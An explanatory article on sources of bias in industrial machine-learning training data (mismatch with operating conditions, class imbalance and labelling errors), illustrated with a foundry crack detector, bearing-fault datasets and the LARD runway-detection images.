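# Sources of bias in industrial training data: mismatch with operating conditions, class imbalance and labelling errors

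## What is bias in industrial training data?

Bias in training data is a systematic difference between the examples engineers use to build a machine-learning model and the task the model has to perform in use. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from recorded examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Manufacturers use it for tasks that are hard to describe in written instructions, such as finding cracks in metal parts, recognising pedestrians from a moving car or predicting how fast an airliner will climb. Biased data in such products can let a defective part leave the factory or cause a car to keep driving when it should brake.

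Three faults are common in industrial training data. The examples may come from conditions that differ from those where the model will be used. The cases that matter most, usually the dangerous ones, may be so rare that the data contains hardly any. Some of the recorded measurements or labels may also be wrong.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, each training example consists of an input and a label. For example, suppose a foundry casts metal parts and photographs each one at the end of the line. About 1% of the parts have a crack. The foundry's engineers collect 10,000 photographs as inputs, and an inspector examines every part and records "cracked" or "sound" as the label. Because the photographs come from an ordinary production run, 100 show cracked parts and 9,900 show sound ones.

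The engineers then choose a model: a mathematical function f with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given a photograph x, the function returns a score between 0 and 1, and a high score is supposed to mean a crack. The scores are arbitrary at first. A training program works out a penalty for each example, the loss, which grows as the score moves away from the recorded label y (1 for cracked, 0 for sound). It averages the penalties over all n examples,

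(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this average. Then it does so again, many thousands of times.

Every example has the same weight in that average, 1/n. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the car supplier Bosch, contrasts this with safety engineering, where risk is exposure (how often something happens) times severity (how bad it is). The average loss reflects exposure, because common cases make up more of the data, but it does not reflect severity unless somebody adds it, for instance by giving some examples extra weight. In the foundry, the cracked parts supply 1% of the terms in the sum, however serious the consequences of missing a crack.

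A model with enough parameters can fit accidental details of its training examples and then fail on new ones, so engineers evaluate it on data it was not trained on. They divide the data into a training set, which sets the parameters, a validation set for comparing versions of the model during development, and a test set for the final estimate of performance. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, makes keeping the three sets separate and independent a formal objective. In one of its worked examples, a model predicts the climb rates of flights over Europe from roughly 370 million samples. The developers set aside a random 5% of the samples for testing and a fifth of the remainder for validation, which leaves about 280 million for training. A random split makes the three sets resemble one another but does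 not make them resemble next year's traffic, so a biased model can still pass its test.

### Data as part of the specification

In conventional engineering, someone writes down what a component must do, a programmer turns that into instructions, and a tester checks the result against the written requirement. For a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

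Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a data set is part of the specification and should meet the same demands as the written part, including correctness, completeness and consistency. They use the example of a requirement for a pedestrian detector. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. "Person" is closer to the intended meaning but vaguer, and its dictionary entry leads to "human", which doesn't help in interpreting a grid of pixel values. Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. The problem is worst in the tasks where machine learning works best, because those tasks have a wide gap between the concept in the requirement and the data that the system receives. The examples therefore have to specify what the written definition leaves open.

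That position is more modest than the one in the National Academies' report, and it probably describes practice better. The foundry can specify that its detector must flag 95% of cracks longer than two millimetres, but it cannot write down how a crack differs from a scratch in a photograph, so it depends on the 10,000 examples for that. EASA (2026) similarly argues, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process that produced it.

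A specification made of training examples will have gaps because no one can collect every combination of inputs. The National Academies explain that safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between several training examples should get an answer between theirs. This is hard to guarantee for some algorithms. Faults in the examples also become faults in the specification. If a foundry photographs only aluminium parts, its specification does not cover bronze. If an inspector records a scratch as a crack, the specification contains a wrong requirement that no reviewer will find by reading a document.

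### The operational design domain

Engineers can judge whether a data set matches the conditions of use only if someone has stated those conditions. Such a statement is usually called an operational design domain (ODD), a term from vehicle automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These include limits of weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. One of the standard's examples is a driverless truck that carries parts from a particular sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a set route and only in daylight. The first edition, issued in January 2014, used the term "driving mode" instead, which SAE International now advises against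 as imprecise because it leaves out many of the conditions in an ODD.

The ISO standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sets out a hierarchical scheme for writing an operational design domain (ODD). Shipping, rail and aviation have also borrowed the idea, but the terms can differ. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA calls the conditions for a whole system its "operational domain" and keeps "ODD" for the learned component inside it. The component's ODD is more detailed, giving the range of each parameter and how often different values occur, so that engineers can use it to guide data collection and check whether a data set is complete and representative. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization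 for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, note that car makers build an ODD from driving scenarios, whereas their own method for aircraft starts from the data.

An operational design domain (ODD) can also be defined for systems other than vehicles. The foundry's ODD might list the alloys it casts, the shapes of the parts, the camera position, the lamp brightness and the amount of dust on the surface. Engineers can then compare the photographs with the list, though it is hard to prove that a set of images covers it.

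### Bias, fairness and the three sources

In everyday use, a biased algorithm is one that treats people unfairly, for example by rejecting job applicants of one sex more often. The engineering sense is wider. A detector that misses cracks in bronze parts because its training data contained only aluminium is biased, even though it treats no group unfairly. A pedestrian detector whose training data contains hardly any wheelchair users is biased in both senses, because its technical gap is also unfair to them. EASA treats these issues separately, placing the labelling and representativeness of data under assurance and non-discrimination under ethics.

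Delseny and colleagues list the sources of bias in industrial data under the heading "Fairness", but the sources they describe are engineering problems. The data may not be representative of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The training samples may be unbalanced, or errors in acquiring or labelling the data may lead to misclassified examples. The list comes from a working group of engineers from aeronautics, rail and car companies, including Airbus, SNCF and Renault, who met within DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Canadian research programme.

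The same passage uses "bias" for any regularity that a model picks up from its data, and some of these are useful. For example, a dark line across a casting is a sign of a crack. Other regularities hold only in the data collected. The textbook example is a classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves, and the National Academies describe a similar one that treated snow as evidence that an animal was a bear rather than a dog. Such a model works well only while the animals appear against their usual backgrounds.

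The DEEL list is weak evidence on its own. It takes up two sentences, with no measurements or ranking, in a document whose contributors call it a snapshot of unfinished work. It gains some support from the National Academies, who arrived at nearly the same list four years later when they asked why machine vision makes mistakes: gaps in training data, a tendency to favour common cases over rare ones, and errors in human annotation. They add a fourth item, accidental correlations such as the snow in the bear photographs. This can reasonably be counted as mismatch, since bears also appear on bare ground and were presumably rarely photographed there.

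### The formal view

The three sources can be described more precisely using probability. Let the joint distribution p(x, y) be the probability that a randomly drawn case has input x and correct answer y. One such distribution describes the training data and another describes the conditions of use. Training lowers the average loss under the training distribution, while the foundry cares about errors under the distribution of use. Abrecht and colleagues add that developers never have direct access to the distribution of use. They have only samples, and the validation and test sets are also samples that may have the same systematic defects.

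A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y given x) = p(y) · p(x given y).

Here p(x) is how often each kind of photograph occurs, p(y) is how often parts are cracked or sound, and p(y given x) is the chance that a part with a given photograph is cracked. Each source of bias mainly affects one of these quantities.

When training data do not match the operational design domain (ODD), the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and operation. For example, when a foundry replaces its lamps, photographs that used to be rare become common, or kinds of photograph appear that the training set never contained, but the definition of a cracked part stays the same.

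Class imbalance concerns p(y). Unlike the other sources of bias, it can arise even when the training data matches the conditions of use exactly. In the foundry, 1% of the parts are cracked and 1% of the photographs show cracks, so the data is representative in this respect. However, it suits the task poorly, because the foundry wants to find cracks, but the average loss gives cracked parts only a hundredth of the weight and the model has only 100 examples of them to learn from. If the engineers add cracked parts until they make up half the training set, they remove the shortage but introduce a mismatch in p(y).

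Label errors change p(y given x). With the usual loss functions, the score that minimises the average loss for one kind of photograph equals the share of those photographs labelled "cracked". If the inspector wrongly records every fifth scratched part as cracked, a model that fits the data as well as possible will give scratched parts a score of 0.2, although none of them is cracked. Acquisition errors, which are faults in the recorded input, are harder to classify because they can affect either distribution. A smeared lens changes p(x), whereas a wrong time stamp can attach one part's photograph to another part's verdict, which changes p(y given x).

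The word "mainly" is needed because the factors are not independent. Suppose a thin line shows on 80% of cracked parts and 1% of sound ones. Among 10,000 parts with 100 cracked, the line appears on 80 cracked parts and 99 sound ones, so a part with the line has about a 45% chance of being cracked. If a worn mould then raises the share of cracked parts to 5% without changing how cracks look, the line appears on 400 cracked parts and 95 sound ones, and the chance rises to about 81%. The worn mould changed only p(y) directly, but p(y given x) changed as a result, and so did p(x), because photographs with the line are now more common.

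Real cases mix the sources of bias. A new alloy may make the parts shinier, make them crack more often in the mould, and confuse an inspector who trained on the old one. The input x can also mean two things. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of conditions that people can describe, such as weather or time of day, from the distribution of sensor readings that the model receives. An operational design domain (ODD) describes conditions, and only coarsely, since nobody can list every property of the world that affects a pixel. An ageing camera changes the readings even when every condition in the ODD stays the same.

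### Measuring a crack detector

Suppose the foundry tests its trained model on another 10,000 parts, of which 100 are cracked. The engineers choose a threshold, and the system flags every part that scores above it.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 70 | 9,830 | 9,900 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The 20 cracked parts that passed are missed detections, and the 70 sound parts that were flagged are false alarms. Recall is the share of faulty parts that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged parts that are faulty, here 80 of 150, or 53%. The share of correct verdicts is 99.1%, but a system that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

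Recall and precision both depend on the threshold. If the engineers lower it, the system might flag 400 parts and catch 95 of the 100 cracks, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 24%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a missed crack costs compared with rechecking a sound part.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only how well the scores rank the parts, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cracked part has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound part. The 100 cracked and 9,900 sound parts form 990,000 such pairs. If the cracked part has the higher score in 940,500 of them, the AUROC is 95%. A model that assigned scores at random would have an AUROC near 50%, and one that scored every cracked part above every sound part would reach 100%.

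## How does training data come to differ from the conditions of use?

Training data can differ from the conditions of use in two ways. In a support gap, some conditions that occur in use have no examples in the training data. In a density mismatch, the training data covers the conditions but in different proportions from those in use. Engineers can often correct a density mismatch by giving some examples more weight. They can close a support gap only by collecting new data or by restricting the conditions in which the system is used.

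### Support gap and density mismatch

Let p_train(x) and p_use(x) be how often an input x occurs in the training data and in use, respectively. A support gap is the set of inputs with p_use(x) > 0 and p_train(x) = 0. A density mismatch exists for inputs where both are above zero but unequal.

The first term comes from statistics, where the support of a distribution is the set of points with a probability density above zero. Fang, Lu and colleagues distinguish four cases in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023). The training data and the conditions of use may have the same support, the training data may cover more than use requires, use may extend beyond the training data, or the two may overlap only in part. A support gap exists in the last two cases, which Fang and colleagues consider more common today because of the way people collect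 data.

Suppose half the parts in the foundry are aluminium and half are bronze, but 9,000 of the 10,000 training photographs show aluminium. That is a density mismatch. If the foundry then starts casting magnesium, which appears in no photograph, the training data also has a support gap. The two can be hard to tell apart in a finite data set. If one part in 50,000 is steel, a random sample of 10,000 photographs has about an 82% chance of containing no steel, and it then gives the model no more information about steel parts than if the foundry had never cast any.

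### What reweighting can and cannot repair

The standard correction for a density mismatch is importance weighting. The training program multiplies the loss of each example by the ratio

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x),

so that examples of under-represented conditions count for more. When p_train(x) is above zero everywhere that p_use(x) is, it cancels:

Σ p_train(x) · [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] · loss(x) = Σ p_use(x) · loss(x).

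The left side is the weighted average loss over the training data, and the right side is the average loss in use. In the foundry, aluminium gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and bronze a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the model's average loss is 0.02 on aluminium and 0.20 on bronze, the unweighted average is 0.038. The weighted average is 0.11, which is the average loss for an even mix of the two alloys.

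If the foundry now casts 40% aluminium, 40% bronze and 20% magnesium, the weight for magnesium would be 0.2 divided by zero, and there is no magnesium photograph to apply it to. The weighted average is 0.088 however well or badly the model handles magnesium, while the loss in use is 0.088 plus a fifth of the loss on magnesium. Minimising the weighted average therefore does not train the model to handle magnesium well. Fang and colleagues proved that whenever use extends beyond the training data, the weighted average is lower than the true average loss for every possible model, provided the loss is always above zero.

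A model may still do well by luck in conditions its training data doesn't cover. Fang and colleagues showed this by training a model to tell red points from blue ones in a grid of four squares. The training data covered only the two left-hand squares, with red above blue, while use covered all four. Weighting the training points to match the conditions of use gave every point the same weight, 1/2, so it didn't change what the model learned. When the right-hand squares were also red above blue, the model extended its dividing line across the grid and did very well. When the right-hand colours were swapped, the same method scored 50%, no better than guessing. The training data was identical in both cases, so it could not be used to predict which result would occur.

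Their own method works in the second grid by adding data. It starts from a small labelled sample from the conditions of use and separates the examples that resemble the training data from those that do not. It uses the first group to estimate the weights and adds the second to the training set. In the grid, one example from each square was enough. The grid is a very easy problem, but the method also did better than weighting alone on standard image collections. In *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), which deals with training sets that lack individual labels, combining weighted training data with a small sample from the conditions of use tended to beat training on either one alone.

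Even for a density mismatch, weighting makes averages less stable. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally stable average. The foundry's 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show bronze, have an effective size of 3,600 after weighting. If only 10 showed bronze, each would need a weight of 500 and the effective size would fall to about 40. *Mandoline* (2021) describes the same problem when engineers estimate the weights from data. If training and use barely overlap, a few examples in the overlap receive nearly all the weight.

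Weighting also helps some models more than others. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, predicted whether participants in a large British health study smoked, training on 90,000 people and testing on 9,000 with a different age mix. Weighting improved a simple linear model, which could not fit every age well. It made a more flexible model worse, because that model already fitted both age groups and the weights only added random variation. Dockès and colleagues also point out that engineers need some knowledge of the conditions of use to calculate the weights, and that weighting cannot make up for people missing from the training data, such as women in a study of men.

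### Collecting what is easy to collect

Developers usually begin with the data they can easily get, which statisticians call convenience sampling. Recordings from one site or one season produce both kinds of mismatch. A foundry that takes its photographs in January gets too many images of dim afternoons and none of summer sunlight.

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a study by Airbus and the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, used photographs taken from an aircraft as it landed at 27 airports in the United States. Pictures from the same airport were very similar because the aircraft approached the same runways along nearly the same path. Chigot and colleagues considered the collection so redundant that they trained on only 1,000 of the real images. More landings at those airports would not have added runways in other countries.

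Dockès and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where collecting more data from the same sources does not remove a systematic bias. Even an independently collected data set may not reveal the bias, because patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit everywhere.

How examples are selected also determines whether weighting can help. Dockès and colleagues simulated a program that estimates tumour volume from a scan. When they discarded some scans because of how the image looked, the mix of images changed but the relation between image and tumour volume did not, so weights could restore the mix. In another simulation, they left out mostly patients who had received a low dose of contrast agent, the substance that makes tissue show up in a scan. Because the dose also affects the image, a given image now corresponded to a different average tumour volume, and the model learned a wrong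 relation. Someone with only the finished data set may be unable to tell which kind of selection occurred.

### Substitutes for rare conditions

When a condition is rare or dangerous, engineers often produce it artificially. The resulting examples fill a gap in the training data, but how closely they resemble the real condition varies.

Faults in bearings, the rings of balls or rollers that let a shaft turn, show up in vibration. But a bearing can run for years before it fails, so laboratories damage new ones on purpose to collect data. The widely used Case Western Reserve University dataset contains only artificial damage, according to *Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis Based on Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020). The Paderborn dataset has 6 undamaged bearings, 12 with artificial damage and 14 worn out in accelerated laboratory ageing tests. None of the Paderborn bearings has damage to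 the balls or rollers themselves, so the dataset lacks a type of fault that can occur in use.

Artificial damage can differ greatly from natural wear. *Novel features for the detection of bearing faults in railway vehicles* (2023) compares two bearings for the motor of a commuter train. One had a single artificial pit in its outer ring, about 3.5 mm across and 1.5 mm deep. The other had run about 1.5 million km in service and had damage across the outer ring, the rolling elements and the cage that holds them. The artificial fault imitated an early stage and the natural one was far advanced, so the bearings differed in the severity of the damage as well as its origin. A model trained only on the pit would still have no examples of damage like the second bearing's.

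Some researchers therefore test models on data that differs from the training data. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023) trained three neural networks on healthy bearings and artificial faults at fixed speeds. It then tested them on 4,059 signals from bearings with genuine faults caused by accelerated wear, and on a rotation speed that was missing from the training data.

Simulated images are the other common substitute. Chigot and colleagues had no real night images in the training set for their runway detector, so they generated night images with a commercial flight simulator. They measured results with average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into a score from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one. A detector trained only on real daytime images scored 58.6 on 200 real daytime images and 15.2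 on 200 real night images from the same airports. Adding 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night images from the simulator to the real training images raised the night score to about 43.

That is strong evidence that simulation can partly close a gap, although the same detectors still scored more than 20 points lower at night than by day. It is less clear how much the night images themselves helped. The simulated set was ten times larger than the real one and covered 199 airports instead of 19, so some of the improvement may come from the extra airports. Chigot and colleagues give no night scores for simulated sets without night images.

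Realistic images are weak evidence that a simulator covers real conditions. In *PASS*, which describes a simulator for aircraft approaches, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that plausible rendering does not guarantee that an error model developed in simulation will hold in reality. Engineers often measure the average distance between a set of real images and a set of simulated ones, but Zhu and colleagues note that a small average distance does not show that the simulated set covers the variation in the real one. For instance, a simulator that reproduces clear days perfectly but omits haze could score well if haze is uncommon in the real set.

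### Changes after collection

A data set that once matched the conditions of use can stop matching them. Replacing a sensor is the most abrupt case, because it affects every input at once. If the foundry buys a camera with a different lens and resolution, the old photographs will not look quite like the new ones, even though the parts are the same. Dockès and colleagues list three causes of mismatch in medicine that include different recording devices, changes in the population over time and new rules for recording diagnoses.

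Processes also drift gradually as tools wear, suppliers change and machines run at different speeds. At first this usually causes a density mismatch, as conditions that were once rare become common. It becomes a support gap when the process moves beyond any recorded conditions. Even small changes can make a model perform poorly. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* (2020) compares models on vibration data from the Paderborn bearings under three working conditions, and in most cases a model trained under one condition did poorly under another. The performance of factory inspection systems drops similarly when they are moved to a new line or product.

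### A missing factor in the operational design domain

Engineers look for gaps in the training data by comparing it with the operational design domain (ODD), so they will overlook any factor that the ODD omits. Suppose the foundry's ODD does not mention the release agent that workers spray into the mould. If the foundry switches to an agent that leaves grey stains on the parts, the stained parts will still fall within the ODD, even though no training photograph shows such stains.

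Kaakai, Adibhatla, Pai and Escorihuela call such cases "novelty" data because they lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if it included one more parameter. An ODD can also be too narrow. In their example of a learned component for aircraft take-off, the ODD allows speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and will learn only in operation that the limit should have been Mach 0.5. The example also has too little take-off data from below sea level, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the rest of the system has to handle airports below sea level.

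Writing a complete ODD in advance may be unrealistic for complicated environments. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) argues that experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but that some links between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand, especially where weather is involved. The paper proposes calculating the ODD from recorded data instead. That should capture links that experts miss, but an ODD derived from the training data will have the same gaps as that data, so the recordings have to come from a wider source.

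*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reported interviews with ten practitioners, mostly from car and telecommunications companies. Six said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for when it was complete. One, working on automated driving, asked how much of the data should come from darkness, rain and snow. Another quoted an instruction to "collect data under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Four said they lacked guidelines for choosing data, and the researchers found that selection often followed undocumented habits.

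Three interviewees also said that the design domain itself was unclear, and Heyn and colleagues identified as a theme that it depended on the available data. This reverses the intended order, in which engineers first decide where a system should work and then collect data to match. Ten interviews cannot show how common the problem was across industry, and safety guidance for machine learning has developed since. But the interviews do explain how training data can still differ from operating conditions in a company that has a documented operational design domain (ODD).

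### The LARD runway images

The LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) data sets are a well-documented example, because their makers wrote down an operational design domain (ODD), found it too narrow and replaced it. The data sets contain images for training a detector to find the runway in pictures from a camera on a landing aircraft. Later stages of the system calculate the aircraft's position from the runway's position in the image.

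In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) describe version 1 of their runway image dataset, first published in 2023. They found no open collection of runway images from a pilot's angle, so they made most of theirs with Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views from satellite imagery. The training set has 14,433 simulated images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set adds other airports and 103 real images, which they took from landing videos and labelled by hand. The operational design domain (ODD) limited the task to clear daylight, fully visible runways and a single runway to land on.

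Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledged that the set has few images in which the runway fills much of the picture, as it does just before touchdown. They also noted that Google does not disclose how its tool processes the satellite images, and that this processing might introduce biases of its own. Version 1's restriction to single-runway airports turned out to matter more. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) point out in *LARD 2.0* that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Version 1 matched its own ODD in this respect, but the ODD left out most of the traffic that a landing system for airliners would meet.

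Version 2, presented in a talk in 2025 and in a full paper in March 2026, covers 260 of the world's 300 busiest airports, leaving out those with poor satellite images. Most of the 260 have several runways. Version 2 also redefines the approach cone, the set of positions and angles that an aircraft may have while landing.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 to 5,560 m) | 280 to 6,000 m |
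| Sideways angle from the centreline | up to 4° | up to 3° |
| Angle of descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | up to 10° | up to 24°; 18.5° within 2,500 m |
| Roll (banking) | up to 10° | up to 30° beyond 4,500 m; 15° from there to 2,500 m; 10° closer in |

The two versions measure distance from different points. Version 1 uses the aiming point 300 metres past the start of the runway, so its nearest images come from aircraft already over the tarmac. But version 2 stops 280 metres before the runway begins. Bougacha and colleagues describe the new cone as tighter, and it is tighter in sideways angle and at the near end, but the ranges for descent, pitch and yaw are wider.

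The images come from Google Earth Studio, the map services Bing Maps and ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. For each of about 980 runways, the generator rendered 30 random aircraft positions with all five sources. Before labelling the images, the team had to correct an open database of runway coordinates that was often wrong by several metres.

Version 2 also changed how positions are distributed within the cone. The version 1 generator placed most aircraft near the middle of each range, much as pilots do, while version 2 draws positions evenly across it. Extreme positions are therefore much more common in the data than in real landings. This density mismatch is useful because the data covers the whole cone, and developers could restore realistic proportions with weights from recorded flights.

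The plan would have produced about 147,000 images, and around 110,000 remained after quality control. The losses were uneven across image sources. In the 2025 talk *LARD 2.0*, which gives slightly different totals, Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues counted 26,959 images from Flight Simulator and only 18,125 from Bing Maps. The rejected images included those where the camera would have been inside a hillside or underground, and those with blurred runway markings. Such rules probably remove more images of airports in hilly country, so cleaning the data would create a new density mismatch.

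Bougacha and colleagues used the new set for two experiments, the first on runways just outside the ODD. At an airport with several runways, an aircraft lined up with one often has others in view and may be slightly outside their approach cones. The researchers assigned a runway to an "extended" band if some parameter exceeded its limit but stayed within twice that limit. They trained one detector with only the in-domain runways as targets and another with both groups, then tested them at airports that neither had been trained on. The test set contained 53,610 in-domain runways and 8,178 in the extended band.

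| Targets in training | AP, in-domain runways only | AP, both groups | Extended AP | Extended-band runways found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain only | 69.7 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 4,632 |
| Both groups | 62.7 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 7,808 |

The first detector found just over 56% of the extended-band runways and the second about 95%. The first result understates how well detectors generalise beyond their data, because the extended-band runways were visible but unlabelled in the first detector's training images, and the training program penalised it for marking them. Fang and colleagues' definition considers pairs of input and label, and in those terms the training data included the views but did not pair them with the label "runway".

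Including the extended band lowered AP inside the ODD from 69.7 to 62.7. Part of the fall comes from the in-domain score, which counts a correctly located runway in the extended band as a false alarm. The extended AP removes this penalty by treating such runways as targets where that improves the score, and on this measure the second detector scores slightly higher. The penalty is fair if a report of the neighbouring runway could mislead the aircraft, but unfair if a later stage discards such reports.

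In the second experiment, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors of the same design: one on each source, one on each combination of four sources, and one on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on everything else. Detectors trained on Bing Maps or ArcGIS, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, transferred fairly well between the two and less well to the other sources. Google Earth Studio, which combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings, was the best single source. Training on all five gave the best average result.

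The detector with all five sources also had about five times as many images, so variety is not the only possible reason for its lead. But a shortage of images cannot explain X-Plane's failure, because X-Plane supplied the second-largest number. Since all five sources rendered the same planned positions, the experiment also suggests what can happen when the scene stays the same and the sensor changes.

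All of those test images were simulated, so the experiment shows how well detectors transfer between simulators but not how well they transfer to real cameras. Pagetti and colleagues ran a detector on video of one real landing, at Lanzarote, which is not in the data set, but one flight is too few to measure performance. The catalogue entry for *LARD* lists more than 1,800 labelled pictures from real landings in a later release of version 1, but such pictures do not always count towards the main score. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) trains detectors on 11,546 simulated images from version 1 and reserves the real ones for the test set, but it measures average precision on a validation set of 2,886 simulated images.

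## What does a model do in conditions its training data left out?

A model produces an answer for any input in the right format, even one from conditions its training data left out. In those conditions, the answer depends on the kind of mathematical function the engineers chose and on features that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. The answer may still be correct, but when it is wrong, the score often doesn't indicate the error and can be more extreme than the scores of familiar cases.

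### Extrapolation

Many functions fit the training examples about equally well but differ elsewhere. Suppose the foundry wants to predict how long a casting takes to solidify, and the true time in seconds is half the square of the wall thickness in millimetres. The recorded castings all have walls 8 to 12 mm thick. One model fits a straight line to these records, and another predicts the time of the recorded casting closest in thickness.

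| Wall thickness | 4 mm | 8 mm | 10 mm | 12 mm | 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time (s) | 8 | 32 | 50 | 72 | 200 |
| Straight line (s) | −10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 150 |
| Most similar casting (s) | 32 | 32 | 50 | 72 | 72 |

Both models match the records to within two seconds. At 20 mm the line's prediction is 50 seconds too low and the copy's is 128 seconds too low, while at 4 mm the line predicts a negative time. An engineer can't tell from the records which model is better outside their range, because the difference comes entirely from the choice of function. An engineer who knew the physics could choose a quadratic formula and extrapolate well, but nobody has such a formula for what a crack looks like in a photograph.

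Photographs also leave much more room for extrapolation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is made up of 150,528 numbers, and a new image can differ from the training data in any combination of them. A change that looks trivial to a person, such as slightly more sensor noise, alters nearly all of the numbers.

### Why the score can be confident and wrong

A classifier usually turns its result into a score with the formula

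score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a number that the network calculates from the input. Suppose a very simple crack detector uses only the darkness d of the darkest streak on a part. Sound aluminium parts have a d near 1 and cracked ones a d near 3, and training has arrived at z = 4(d − 2). A typical sound part then scores 0.02 and a typical cracked part 0.98.

The foundry now casts bronze, which is darker, and a sound bronze part has a d of 6. Its z is 16 and its score is 0.9999999, so the detector is more confident that this part is cracked than it is for a typical real crack. The detector can also miss a crack with high confidence. If an overexposed photograph lightens a crack until its d is 0.5, the score is 0.002.

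The score reflects how far an input lies from the dividing line, not whether similar inputs occurred in training. Many large networks behave the same way because they consist of linear pieces. Along any straight path away from the data, z eventually changes at a constant rate, and the score usually heads towards 0 or 1. Pulling the score back towards 0.5 for unfamiliar inputs would require penalising confident answers on them, but the loss covers only the training examples.

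### Shortcuts

The classifier that relied on snow to tell huskies from wolves had learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. Training often produces models that rely on shortcuts because shortcuts are easy to detect. If the foundry's inspector photographed all the cracked parts on a blue mat and the sound ones on the conveyor belt, the mat would be easier to detect than a hairline crack, and relying on it would lower the loss just as well.

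Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to its questioners' unintended cues. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists the properties of medical scanners and the noise of particular sensors among the features that models have exploited. Both are hard for people to notice in the data.

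Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced a shortcut of this kind in chest X-rays. To imitate the early pandemic, when images of COVID-19 patients were scarce, they added a small public collection, which included patients with and without the disease, to a large older hospital collection in which nobody had it. Their classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the small collection's images without the disease and in none of the older collection's. The classifier used image features from a network that another team had trained on X-rays and their captions. When Kauffmann and colleagues examined which pixels made that network treat two COVID-19 images as similar, they found text-like markings printed on the scans.

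The training data included 168 images without COVID-19 from the small collection, so this combination was not entirely missing. But the 2,552 images from the older collection, where the markings did not prevent a correct answer, far outnumbered them.

### Anomaly detectors and unfamiliar images

Factories have few photographs of defects, so many use one-class anomaly detection, which trains only on normal examples and flags whatever differs from them. A new lamp can make a photograph differ from those examples just as a scratch can, so the system may flag parts that have no defect.

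PatchCore, a widely used detector, shows how this happens. It passes each normal photograph through an image network that other researchers trained earlier for general use, and obtains a list of numbers, or features, for every small patch of the picture. It stores a representative selection of these in a memory bank. For a new photograph with patch features z_p and stored features m, the score is

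score = max over p of ( min over m of ‖z_p − m‖ ).

Each patch gets the distance to its closest stored counterpart, and the worst patch decides the score for the whole part.

Suppose ordinary patches lie at a distance of 1, a cracked patch lies at 3, and the threshold is 2. If a new lamp adds 1.5 to every distance, ordinary patches rise to 2.5 and the system flags every part. The cracked parts still score higher, at 4.5, so the AUROC stays the same and raising the threshold would solve the problem.

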